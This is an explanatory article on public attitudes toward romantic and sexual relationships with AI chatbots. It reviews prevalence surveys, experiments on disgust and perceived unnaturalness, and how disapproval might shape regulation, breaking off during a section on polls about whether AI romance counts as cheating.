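# Public moral attitudes toward intimacy with AI, and their influence on regulation

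## Intimacy with AI, and how disapproval could shape rules

Human-AI intimacy is a romantic or sexual relationship, or sustained romantic or sexual conversation, between a person and an AI system. In October 2025 Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call centre operator, held a wedding in Okayama, Japan, with Klaus, a persona she had shaped in ChatGPT after a video game character. Klaus appeared on a smartphone, and a wedding specialist read out the vows the chatbot had generated. Japanese law does not recognise such marriages. In Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025), Noguchi says the relationship ended impulses to self-harm that visits to doctors had not resolved. She is wary of depending on it too much, and has cut her use of ChatGPT from more than ten hours a day to under two. She says people online have responded with "cruel words".

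Many people disapprove of relationships like this one, and since 2023 regulators, legislatures and AI companies have restricted them. Noguchi's marriage carries a risk, which she names herself, and has drawn hostility from people it does not affect. A rule against such relationships could be a response to either. It is hard to tell which, because both usually create pressure for restriction.

### What the term covers

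A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company builds, or a person uses, to sustain a personal relationship over many conversations. Each law defines the term differently. Replika and Character.AI are well-known companion apps, but many people use a general assistant instead, as Noguchi did. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. OpenAI's systems, chiefly ChatGPT, accounted for 36.7 per cent of the platforms mentioned, Character.AI for 2.6 per cent and Replika for 1.6 per cent. These figures rely on a language model's classification of the posts. The gap is probably smaller outside that forum, since Replika's users have a forum of their own.

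People often start these relationships without planning to. Of the same posts, 10.2 per cent described a relationship that grew out of practical use, and 6.5 per cent came from people who had sought one. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes "Vera", a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, married to a man, who began by asking AI to calculate the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was exchanging declarations of love with a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which she says "just kind of happened".

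This makes rules hard to draft. A law aimed at companion apps would miss Vera and Noguchi, while a law covering every chatbot that could act as a companion would also cover homework helpers. Microsoft restricts the use instead of the product by forbidding users of its assistant Copilot from creating "virtual girlfriends or boyfriends". OpenAI's usage policies did not specifically mention romance when Reuters looked at them in December 2025.

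People can also have romance with a chatbot without sex, or sex without romance. Some have a devoted partnership with little or no sex in it. Others engage in erotic role-play, sexual conversation in which the user and the chatbot act out a scene by text or voice, and would not call it a relationship at all. Researchers have no agreed definition of intimacy with AI. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and used "intimacy" to include friendship and even pet-keeping, because some participants also related to their AI in those ways. The narrower sense, romance or sex, is more useful for studying rules. Friendship then falls under emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot that a user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. "Relationship" refers to what the person does and feels,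 not to whether the software has feelings.

### How common it is

About 2.4 per cent of American adults who use the internet had a romantic chat with an AI in the six months before May 2026. This estimate combines two results from a YouGov survey that Rainie and Husser (2026) ran for Elon University and reported in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Of 4,031 adults, 27 per cent used AI for some social or personal purpose, and 9 per cent of those ticked "romantic chat". Given the survey's margin of error on that 9 per cent, the overall share could be between about 1.4 and 3.4 per cent.

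Much larger figures circulate, but most of them measure something else. The 27 per cent figure, for example, includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) counts any use of a companion by 13- to 17-year-olds, romantic or otherwise. Narrower questions produce much lower figures. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from the Pew Research Center's panel in February 2026, and found that 10 per cent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship.

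Time frames matter as much. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6 per cent of American adults, asked in November 2025, had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. A commentary for clinicians, Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026), states that roughly one adult in five "has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner", which would include people who did so only once. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, surveyed 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent said they "often" chatted with an AI that acts like a committed partner, and another 34 per cent had tried it. "Often" was the top of a four-point scale that did not specify a number of days, so respondents may have meant different frequencies by it.

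The choice of noun can also affect poll results in unexpected ways. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* compared several polls. A Texas counselling firm, using SurveyMonkey, found that nearly 30 per cent of 1,012 adults had had a romantic "relationship" with an AI. Match.com and the Kinsey Institute found that 16 per cent had had a romantic "interaction". Interactions ought to outnumber relationships, so something other than behaviour explains the difference. A Family Studies/YouGov survey of adults under 40 found that 1 per cent said they had an AI companion.

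Estimates of how common AI romance is depend partly on who is surveyed. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), a paper that develops a questionnaire on love for AI, found that 341 of its 899 participants (38 per cent) had been in an AI romance at some time, but they were not a random sample, so the figure cannot be generalised to any population. Willoughby and colleagues used a commercial panel with quotas for sex, region and race, which is better but still not random. Company totals have another weakness, because they can include abandoned accounts. For example, the often-repeated claim that about 40 per cent of Replika's ten million users call the AI a partner or spouse is based on registered accounts.

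The low estimates may be too low because people who expect mockery may not admit to intimacy with AI, even in an online form. Correcting for this could raise the 2.4 per cent estimate somewhat, but hardly to 30 per cent. Among young adults, the share is probably several times the national one; Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

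### Four things that disapproval can mean

Stigma is disapproval that marks a person as lesser for what they are or do. A member of the Reddit forum who wanted to marry a robot received a message that read "are you mentally insane???" The sender was judging the person, and took the wish to marry a robot as evidence. Self-stigma is the same judgment turned on oneself, as when people think they are pathetic for loving a chatbot.

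Moral disgust is revulsion at conduct felt to be degrading or unnatural, and it differs from fear that someone will be hurt. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the published summary of the May survey, includes written answers from people describing their relationship with AI. One wrote, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me," without mentioning a victim or predicting harm.

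Perceived unnaturalness is the judgment, given in a survey, that an act is "unnatural". It is related to disgust, but people can find something unnatural without feeling revulsion. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) showed Americans descriptions of uses of AI, including a romantic relationship with an AI robot, and asked them to tick whichever qualities applied. "It is unnatural" and "It is risky" were separate boxes, so respondents could tick one without the other.

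A harm-based reason supports a rule by pointing to injury to someone, such as suicide, exploitation or dependence. Another respondent in the Elon survey gave one, saying that AI "is dangerous since it validates almost every feeling or idea." Evidence could support or undermine that claim, and a chatbot that stopped flattering its users would answer the complaint. No such improvement would satisfy the person who finds the whole idea abhorrent. Opposition is called consequence-insensitive when people say they would keep it even if what they oppose proved safe and beneficial.

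Writers freely mix claims of harm with expressions of contempt or disgust. The commentary in Psychiatric Times lists the harms of dependence, grief when a company withdraws a feature, and a data breach that exposed about 1.9 million users of one service, but it also has a section headed "Big AI Panderers". Gizmodo calls preying on loneliness "perhaps the grossest" way that AI firms seek customers, using a word of disgust in an accusation of exploitation. This mixing does not show that the harm is a pretext, but it makes it hard to tell from vocabulary alone why a writer objects.

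### How disapproval could reach a rule

Public disapproval could most obviously shape rules through legislators, who may share it or expect voters to reward them for acting on it. Many voters do disapprove of AI romance. But legislators may also vote for a chatbot law because of a wider unease about AI. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, and people can think that without having any view on AI romance.

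Campaign groups give legislators figures, arguments and often vocabulary. *Secret Soulmates* comes from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, whose stated mission includes strengthening marriage. The report describes Michael Toscano, one of its authors, as a leader in nationwide efforts to pass laws making technology safer for children. It gives legislators two arguments. Willoughby and colleagues report that people who use AI companions have less stable human relationships, though they concede that their data cannot show which came first. They also call AI romances "by their nature 'counterfeit'", an objection that does not depend on any finding about stability.

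Regulators must act under existing statutes, and revulsion is not a ground for action in data protection law. An official who felt it would still need an independent legal reason to act. *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, and that users filled Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal. Companies make their own choices about how to respond to rulings, so the ruling and the removal need separate explanations.

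Investors can worry about a company's reputation, and staff can object to building a product they find distasteful, and neither has to publish a reason. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in April 2025 that digital personas could complement people's social lives once the technology improves and the "stigma" fades. So at least one large company sees disapproval as one obstacle to the product. App stores and payment firms also set content rules for everyone who sells through them. A small companion app that loses its place in a store or its card processing may have to shut down, even if no government has acted.

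Users may not much care which of these bodies is responsible. Pang and colleagues interviewed a woman who was four months into a romance with an AI. She spoke of company controls and legislation together, and described trembling at the thought of losing her AI partner to "the edicts of the platform".

### Four questions to ask of any rule

Since the motives are mixed and some of the routes are private, the text of a rule rarely settles where it came from. Four questions help:

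- Whom does it restrict, minors or adults?
- What reason did its makers put on the record?
- Does it single out romance or sex, or does it cover all emotional dependence?
- What event came just before it?

The stated reason for a rule is the natural place to start when judging whether disapproval shaped it, but it is also the easiest evidence to fake. Officials know that "it is revolting" sounds weak in court, so they have reason to cite harm whatever their motive. Citing harm therefore proves little unless they also gave evidence of it, whereas a failure to cite harm is more informative.

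Disapproval of AI romance is harder to disguise in a rule's scope than in its stated purpose. If the concern is dependence, a rule should cover chatbots that people treat as close friends as well as those they treat as romantic partners. In the Elon survey, 31 per cent of people who used AI for social or personal purposes considered it a friend, and 24 per cent would miss it "a lot" if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, but only 9 per cent had used it for romantic chat. A dependence rule limited to romance would therefore leave out most of the attached users. There can be good reasons for that limit, such as evidence that romance creates stronger attachment, and it is fair to ask whether the rule's makers had any.

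The timing of new restrictions helps to show whether they respond to harm or to a dislike people already had. In October 2024 the family of a 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.AI over his suicide, which followed months of romantic conversation with one of its chatbots. New parental controls came after that and similar cases. Disgust may still have played a part, since a death can prompt people to impose restrictions they already wanted, but a death is sufficient reason for the controls even without disgust.

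A rule that restricts adults without any cited injury to them is the strongest sign of disgust that the public record is likely to offer, though it is not proof. Legislators routinely forbid children things that they let adults decide for themselves, so child protection cannot justify a rule for adults unless its makers argue that nothing narrower would keep children out. If they also cite no injury to adults, most of the respectable explanations are ruled out, and disgust is a strong candidate among those left. But a government may want more marriages and births (Japan's yearly marriages, for example, have roughly halved since 1947), and a company may fear lawsuits or embarrassment in front of its business customers. Copilot's ban on virtual girlfriends and boyfriends fits the pattern because it specifically names romance and makes no exception for adults, but a firm that sells an office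 assistant has commercial reasons that could explain the ban on their own.

In rules that protect minors, disgust is hard to separate from concern about harm. A legislator who votes to keep sexual chatbots from 13-year-olds may sincerely and correctly believe they are dangerous, and may also find them repellent. Either motive would lead to the same vote, so the vote alone doesn't show whether disgust played a part. Disgust can still affect which dangers legislators consider first, how much evidence they think is enough, and how wide a ban they consider proportionate. One way to look for this influence is to check whether the same legislators move as quickly against a non-romantic study helper or game that keeps children up at night just as reliably.

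## Experiments on why people condemn AI romance

If disgust shapes the rules on AI romance, researchers should find it in people who disapprove of such relationships. They can distinguish disgust from judgments about risk and benefit more easily than someone reading a statute can, because they can ask people about each one separately.

The most detailed evidence comes from Eriksson and colleagues, whose survey had separate tick-boxes for "unnatural" and "risky". They recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and 589 people remained after attention checks. The survey covered 100 ways of using or treating AI, half personal and half organisational. Each participant saw twelve, all from one half, and went through them three times: to report any experience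 of them, to tick the qualities that applied, and to rate each from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Roughly 70 people rated each use.

Participants could tick five qualities: risk, benefit to someone, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. The researchers had tested twelve qualities in a pilot with 120 people and kept the five that best predicted acceptability, which did not include disgust.

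| Use of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Ticked "unnatural" | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "benefit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 97% | 42% | 11% |
| Sex with an AI robot | 1.99 | 94% | 33% | 23% |
| Romance with an AI by voice or text | 2.11 | 91% | 46% | 23% |
| An AI robot caring for children | 1.89 | 78% | 86% | 15% |
| An AI psychologist as main source of support | 3.14 | 42% | 81% | 35% |
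| AI emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 58% | 37% | 62% |

Participants rated romance with a robot the most "unnatural" of all 100 uses. They found it exactly as unacceptable as leaving a robot to feed and change children, although twice as many thought the childcare was risky. Four in five thought an AI psychologist was risky, compared with fewer than half for a chatbot romance, yet they rated the psychologist a full point more acceptable. So people don't object to AI romance mainly because they think it more dangerous than other uses of AI.

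Participants rated a sexual relationship with a robot slightly more acceptable than a romantic one, but the difference of 0.10 is too small to mean much with so few raters per item. About twice as many participants saw some benefit in the sexual relationship. If revulsion at the physical act were the main objection, sex should have scored clearly lower than romance, and a text-only romance clearly higher than either.

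### How much each objection counts

Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts how acceptable a use is, on average, from the share of people who ticked each quality. For the 40 personal uses it is:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality runs from 0, if nobody ticked it, to 1, if everybody did. For romance by voice or text the shares are 0.46 for risk, 0.23 for benefit, 0.19 for dishonesty, 0.91 for unnaturalness and 0.14 for reduced accountability. Multiplying these out gives:

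3.90 − 0.48 + 0.63 − 0.22 − 1.45 − 0.02 = 2.36

The actual average was 2.11, slightly lower than the equation predicts. For romance with a robot, the equation predicts 1.91, and the actual average was 1.89.

If nobody thought a chatbot romance risky, the prediction would rise only to about 2.8, well below the scale's neutral point of 4. If risk stayed at 0.46 and unnaturalness fell to zero instead, the prediction would be about 3.8, close to neutral. Taken at face value, this means that a company could persuade everyone its romantic chatbot was safe and the public would still disapprove.

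Low perceived benefit also reduces romance's predicted acceptability. Far more people saw a benefit in turning to AI for emotional support during a crisis than in an AI romance. If romance had the same benefit score as crisis support, its predicted acceptability would be about 3.4. The equation predicts a gap of 1.85 points between the two uses, and benefit accounts for 1.06 of those points, twice as much as unnaturalness. Unnaturalness matters more in the comparison with the AI psychologist. It accounts for 0.78 of a 0.90-point gap and benefit for 0.33, while the psychologist's greater risk narrows the gap.

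These calculations describe a pattern across 40 averages. They do not show what would happen if opinion about one quality changed, because the study did not vary how natural or risky a chatbot seemed and measure the effect on ratings. People who reject AI romance for some other reason may tick "unnatural" because it is the closest available match for their dislike. To address this, the researchers separated people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, then averaged the two groups' ticks so that neither group's attitude could drive the scores. Across all 100 uses, the five qualities then explained 46.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability, down from 91.4 per cent. Much of the pattern therefore remains, but existing attitudes may also account for much of it by influencing which qualities people ticked.

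Benefit is the most doubtful of the five qualities in this respect. The two camps agreed fairly well about which uses were unnatural (a correlation of 0.55) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20), as one would expect if people tick "benefit" for things they already like. Unnaturalness and benefit were also negatively correlated (−0.62) across the 100 uses. The calculation that sets unnaturalness to zero but leaves benefit at 0.23 therefore describes an odd case, an AI romance that everyone considers natural but few consider beneficial. It is safer to conclude that unnaturalness and lack of benefit together matter far more than risk. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent of the variation, so the other three qualities add something that weighing risks against benefits misses.

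Nearly all the raters had little or no experience of AI romance. Their average experience of a voice or text romance was 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1. Across personal uses, people with more experience of a use tended to find it more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34, and to see it as less unnatural. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show whether experience makes people more accepting or whether people who already accept a use are more likely to try it.

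### What people may mean by "unnatural"

People who condemn AI romance may be expressing revulsion or a belief about what a relationship is. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, offers some support for the second explanation. The researchers asked 432 American adults to imagine the world ten years from now and say how each party in a relationship should behave. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI. The relationships included teacher and student, close friends and long-term romantic partners. The questions covered care, authority, exchange and "mating", meaning romantic and sexual conduct.

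The human and AI versions differed most for romantic partnership. Participants who read about two human partners strongly endorsed care and desire between them, while those who read about a human and an AI often resisted both. The two groups had similar views on exchange. Participants also wanted the human to keep at least equal authority in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the human's teacher.

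Someone who thinks a machine can neither give care nor be owed it has a reason to call the romance unnatural and to see little benefit in it, even without feeling disgust. A rating in the 100-use survey is consistent with this. Eriksson and colleagues asked about deleting an AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed". Participants rated this 4.75, on the acceptable side of neutral. It seems that most people do not regard the companion as a person, and they may see a romance with it as a mistake about what it is. However, the relationship study is preliminary and its superintelligent AI differs from the chatbots people now use, so this is only a plausible explanation of why people call the romance "unnatural", and disgust remains another.

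### Opposition that evidence would not move

Researchers can also look for moral conviction by asking opponents what would change their minds. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did this in a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, using representative samples of Americans and several applications of AI. They looked for three signs that an objection is moral: consequence insensitivity, where people object whatever the consequences; quantity insensitivity, where they think a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot; and universalism, where they think it is wrong even in a society that accepts it.

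A minority of participants, from 6 to 44 per cent depending on the application, opposed the use of AI outright. Most of those opponents gave answers showing all three signs, and this was true for companionship. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which had two studies, lists companionship with AI-generated art and legal AI as uses whose opponents mostly disregarded risks and benefits.

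The range of 6 to 44 per cent covers all the applications, and opposition to AI companionship could lie anywhere within it. Even if it were 44 per cent, and only a bare majority of those opponents would hold firm whatever the evidence, they would make up a little over a fifth of the public. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the research, calls the moralisers a minority "despite how loud they are" in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

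That seems inconsistent with an average rating of 2.11 out of 7 for chatbot romance, which implies that most raters found it unacceptable. The difference is probably partly because companionship can include friendship. The strength of the question may also matter, since a person can find something unacceptable without being ready to oppose it outright.

The team also found that attitudes to the different applications were so closely correlated that a single underlying tendency to moralise AI described them best. If that is right, some opposition to AI romance has little to do with romance. Disgust at loving or desiring a machine would not explain well why the same people also object to AI art and AI lawyers. A statistical model of this kind can show which attitudes go together but not which came first. The earlier version nevertheless concludes that the moral attitude emerges first and that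 people rationalise afterwards.

The best evidence that these attitudes are convictions comes from behaviour. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42 per cent less, which is striking because some of their attitudes had been measured more than a year earlier. But the task concerned AI in general rather than AI romance, and people who distrust AI without objecting to it morally would also avoid it.

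In the case of genetically modified food, psychologists have already argued over whether such answers can be taken literally. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64 per cent of their American respondents opposed such food, and that 71 per cent of the opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. They called these opponents absolutists and reported that absolutists were more easily disgusted than other respondents. Edward Royzman and colleagues argued instead that the opposition rests on beliefs about consequences, and that fear explains it better than disgust does.

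The same dispute applies to AI companions. Respondents who are asked to imagine a perfectly safe and beneficial AI partner may not believe one is possible. A woman who expects such products to exploit lonely people may answer "I would still oppose it" because she doubts the premise, and researchers would then wrongly count her as indifferent to consequences. Respondents can also answer "never" in a survey without giving anything up. The percentages are therefore better read as an upper limit on fixed moral opposition than as a count of it.

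*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people who moralised AI typically justified their opposition in practical terms. They may have been using these reasons to justify an intuition, much as in moral dumbfounding, where people keep a judgment after running out of reasons for it. Or the reasons may be sincere, and the question about unshakeable opposition may have measured stubbornness or disbelief. Either way, people who write to legislators about AI companions will mostly cite harm, including those whom evidence of safety would not satisfy.

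### Direct measures of disgust

Madison Williams, Gabriella Petruzzello and Lucia O'Sullivan surveyed 371 adults on how disgusting they found the use of sexual technology, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use*. Participants read six short items about a man or a woman using a sex toy, an erotic chatbot or a sex robot, and rated each from 1 (not at all disgusting) to 7 (extremely disgusting).

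Participants found the chatbot more disgusting than the sex toy and less disgusting than the robot. Men who used any of the three drew higher disgust ratings than women who did, and the gap was widest for sex toys. Women gave higher ratings than men overall, but both sexes judged male users more harshly. All the averages fell around or below the midpoint of the scale, so the average reaction was milder than abhorrence, though a small group may have reacted very strongly.

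Fear of contamination does not easily explain the order of the ratings. People found an erotic chatbot more disgusting than a device that touches the skin, even though a chatbot involves no physical contact or bodily fluids. Williams and her co-authors suggest that disgust rises as the technology becomes more humanlike, perhaps because artificial humans are eerie or because people fear losing human intimacy. Unfamiliarity could also explain the order, since sex toys are common and sex robots are not.

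Disgust at the technology alone also does not easily explain the difference between male and female users, since the chatbot is the same for both. People seem to be judging the user as well, perhaps as a man who could not find a partner, which is closer to stigma. However, the survey measured disgust as a single feeling, without separating worries about hygiene from sexual aversion or moral disapproval.

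In *Moral psychology of sex robots*, Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues recruited visitors to two Helsinki libraries, 172 for a first experiment and 260 for a second. Each participant read a version of a short story set in 2035, in which the main character, alone on a work trip, visits a legal brothel and pays for an hour with either a human or a robot that looks human. The researchers also varied whether the client was married and, in the second experiment, whether the client was a man or a woman. Participants then rated how strongly they condemned the act, paying for such services in general, and the client's character.

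Participants in both experiments condemned clients of robots less than clients of humans. Most of the difference came from married clients. In the second experiment, women rated their condemnation of a married client's act at 4.1 out of 7 if the sex worker was human and 3.4 if it was a robot. Men's ratings were 3.7 and 2.8. For unmarried clients, ratings were only about 0.2 lower if the sex worker was a robot. Sex with a robot is less natural in any ordinary sense, so unnaturalness alone cannot explain why participants condemned it less. Infidelity probably can, because people seem unsure that sex with a robot counts as cheating.

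The second experiment also included a questionnaire measuring how prone people are to pathogen disgust (for example, at stepping on dog poop), sexual disgust (at hearing strangers have sex) and moral disgust (at shoplifting a candy bar). Participants more prone to pathogen disgust judged more harshly only when a married client visited a human sex worker. Pathogen disgust made no detectable difference to judgments about robots.

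Participants more prone to sexual disgust condemned the client more, by about half a point on the seven-point scale for each extra point of proneness, and this link was as strong for robots as for humans. Concern with purity, measured by questions about decency and chastity, had a similar link to condemnation. Aversion to certain kinds of sex therefore predicted condemnation of sex with robots, although fear of germs did not explain it. Koverola and colleagues conclude that people treat sex with a robot as sex.

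These findings have several limitations. The pathogen result came from exploratory analysis of a modest sample, and for judgments of character it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The story described the brothel as impeccably hygienic, which may have eased the worry the researchers wanted to measure. One of the thirteen items used to measure condemnation was whether the act was disgusting, so some link with proneness to disgust was built in. A brothel also differs greatly from a chatbot that someone talks to every evening, and the researchers decline to extend their results to long-term companions in private use. Their findings apply better to erotic role-play than to a devoted relationship with little or no sex.

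### From a disgusting habit to a bad character

Disgust can also affect how people judge someone's character. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, tested this with habits that break no moral rule. In their first experiment, 275 Americans read about a man called John who eats either chips or dead skin from his feet while watching television. John then either shoplifts or masturbates in the toilet of a convenience store. Participants rated him a more immoral person when he ate skin than when he ate chips (4.6 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale), even though the offences were the same.

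In other experiments, participants gave a man with disgusting habits less praise for a kind act, and expected an eight-year-old with ordinary but messy habits to misbehave more than an unusual child who loved vegetables. If intimacy with a chatbot disgusts people even mildly, that disgust alone could lead them to think those who engage in it are untrustworthy or unkind. Laurent and Li did not study AI, and most people presumably find eating one's own skin more revolting than writing love letters to software, so any effect is probably smaller.

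Disgust at John's habits lowered participants' opinion of him, but overall they did not judge his offence more wrong or want a heavier punishment for it. The statistics behind this are messy, with effects in opposite directions that roughly cancel out. Older research made the stronger claim that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, makes people's moral judgments harsher. Laurent and Li cite a meta-analysis in which that effect was small and, after correction for publication bias, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

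### From disgust to support for restriction

Of the four explanations, unnaturalness has the strongest support. Nearly everyone considers AI romance unnatural, and people who disagree about whether a use is acceptable still broadly agree on how natural it is. Low benefit has a similar weight in the equation, but people may see little benefit partly because they already disapprove. Risk has less weight than either, although close to half of the raters saw some, a large enough share to matter to regulators. People report moderate disgust towards erotic chatbots, and those prone to sexual disgust judge the customers of robots more harshly. But no one has put disgust into the same equation as unnaturalness, benefit and risk, so its separate contribution to the condemnation of AI romance is unknown. It could be large if people partly mean "disgusting" when they say "unnatural".

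No published experiment appears to link disgust directly to support for regulating AI companions. Williams and her co-authors measured disgust but did not ask about law. Koverola and colleagues asked whether the client's act was "punishable", but as one item in a general scale of condemnation. Eriksson and colleagues expect public pressure to regulate uses rated high in risk, dishonesty or unnaturalness. This prediction is reasonable, but their survey did not test it.

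The nearest evidence again comes from food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that disgust predicted support for legal restrictions on genetically modified food even after controlling for people's judgments of risk and benefit. Researchers could easily run the same study on companion chatbots. They would need to describe the user as an adult, since concern for children would otherwise dominate the answers, and measure fear as well as disgust to address Royzman's objection. The link might be weaker than the one for food, because people eat what others produce but don't have to take part in a stranger's romance with a chatbot. Many who find such a romance repellent may still think the government shouldn't restrict it.

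## Opinion polls on AI romance and on restricting it

Legislators are more likely to see opinion polls than psychology experiments, and many polls now cover AI romance. A YouGov survey published in June 2026 asked 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong about "AI intimacy companions", a category running from chatbots to sex dolls. Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company, commissioned the survey and shared it with the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in Dawn as *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026). Among people aged 18 to 24, 48 per cent thought these companions would make people happier over the next decade by giving emotional support, as did 47 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 but only a quarter of those aged 55 and over.

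These answers are forecasts and don't measure approval, since someone can expect lonely people to be happier with a chatbot and still find the arrangement degrading. But perceived benefit mattered a lot to people's judgements in the 100-use survey, so the forecasts do suggest that younger adults will judge AI romance less harshly. When YouGov asked about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing, however, fewer 18- to 24-year-olds (32 per cent) than 25- to 34-year-olds (38 per cent) expected an improvement.

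On the same question, the figure for all ages was 50 per cent in Indonesia, 34 per cent in Hong Kong, 24 per cent in Japan, 20 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in Germany and 9 per cent in Britain. Japan was four points above the United States and 26 below Indonesia, which does not fit well with the pollsters' description of "a profound ideological split between Western and Asian markets". Indonesia seems to be the outlier, perhaps partly because online panels there reach a younger and more urban public than those in Germany. Few people in any market wanted an AI doll, the most physical version of the product. Seventeen per cent of all respondents would consider using one and 59 per cent would not.

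Pollsters can ask whether AI romance is wrong, whether it is cheating, whether respondents would try it, and whether the law should restrict it. The answers to these separate questions differ widely, but commentators often use the answer to one as if it settled another.

### Accepting AI romance and wanting it

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that surveys people around the world about AI, asked directly whether AI romantic partners are acceptable. It consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, and 17 per cent consider such partners acceptable, according to *How the World Lives with AI*. Eleven per cent would consider such a relationship themselves. The second figure probably overstates interest in today's chatbots, because Agnew, CIP's research director, says people were describing what they would do if AI became advanced enough.

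Fewer than one in five people accepted AI as a lover, but 54 per cent found AI companions acceptable for lonely people. The latter wording leaves out romance and also names someone who would benefit, and the poll cannot show which change matters more. Either way, a law against companion chatbots in general would have a weaker basis in public opinion than a law against romantic ones.

Very few Americans say they would consider a romance with AI. On 11 May 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults how likely they were, "if given the opportunity", to consider AI "as a potential romantic partner" (*Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner*, 2026). Eighty-eight per cent chose "not likely at all". Only 8 per cent chose a favourable answer, although the scale had three favourable answers and two unfavourable ones.

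On 16 October 2025, YouGov asked 5,484 American adults whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot (*Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship*, 2025), have an erotic one (*Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship*, 2025) or form a deep emotional bond with one (*Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond*, 2025). The most common answer, presumably a flat no, drew 81 per cent for both romance and an erotic relationship, and 61 per cent for an emotional bond. Americans seem to rule out sex and romance with a chatbot equally, as participants in the 100-use survey did, but they seem less sure that they could never become attached to one.

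Young American adults are much more likely to think AI could replace human romance than to be open to an AI partner themselves. The pro-marriage Institute for Family Studies had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults under 40 in 2024. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, 7 per cent of those who were neither married nor cohabiting were open to a romantic partnership with an AI, but a quarter of the whole sample thought AI could replace human romance. That view was held by 28 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women, according to eWeek's *25% of Young Adults Think AI Could Replace Human Romance*. The same survey found liberals more open than conservatives to having an AI friend, according to Blaze Media's *Liberals, heavy porn users more open to having an AI friend*. Blaze is a conservative outlet that clearly welcomes this result, and the result concerns friendship,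 so it is weak evidence of how liberals and conservatives differ over AI romance.

A survey by Joi AI, a companion-app company that sells what it calls "AI-lationships", got a very different result. Gay Express' *AI and Intimacy* reports that the company surveyed 25,000 adults and announced that 55 per cent were open to experimenting sexually with AI or found the idea appealing. Verasight's respondents had to imagine a partner, whereas a passing fantasy was enough to count in Joi AI's total. The company also profits if people think that interest in its product is normal. The large sample does not by itself make the result reliable, because 25,000 people who are unusually curious about AI sex will give a less accurate estimate of public opinion than 1,000 who resemble the population.

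The pollsters with the best samples have mostly asked how people use AI rather than what uses they approve of. AP-NORC, which recruits its panel by random selection, found in a July 2025 poll that relatively few Americans use AI for companionship, though the share is higher among young adults (*Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) also covers use. The evidence on approval therefore comes from weaker samples or from advocacy organisations.

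### Whether it is cheating

Most polls on whether AI romance counts as cheating come from companies with a commercial interest, and the share of respondents who say it does ranges from 24 to 61 per cent. Talker Research, which produces surveys for publicity, questioned 2,000 American adults online in the first week of July 2026, and 24 per cent said that flirting with AI is cheating. According to Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating*, the dating company Match found that 40 per cent of singles consider having an AI partner cheating. Gizmodo cites a survey by the website DatingAdvice and the Kinsey Institute in which the figure was 61 per cent.

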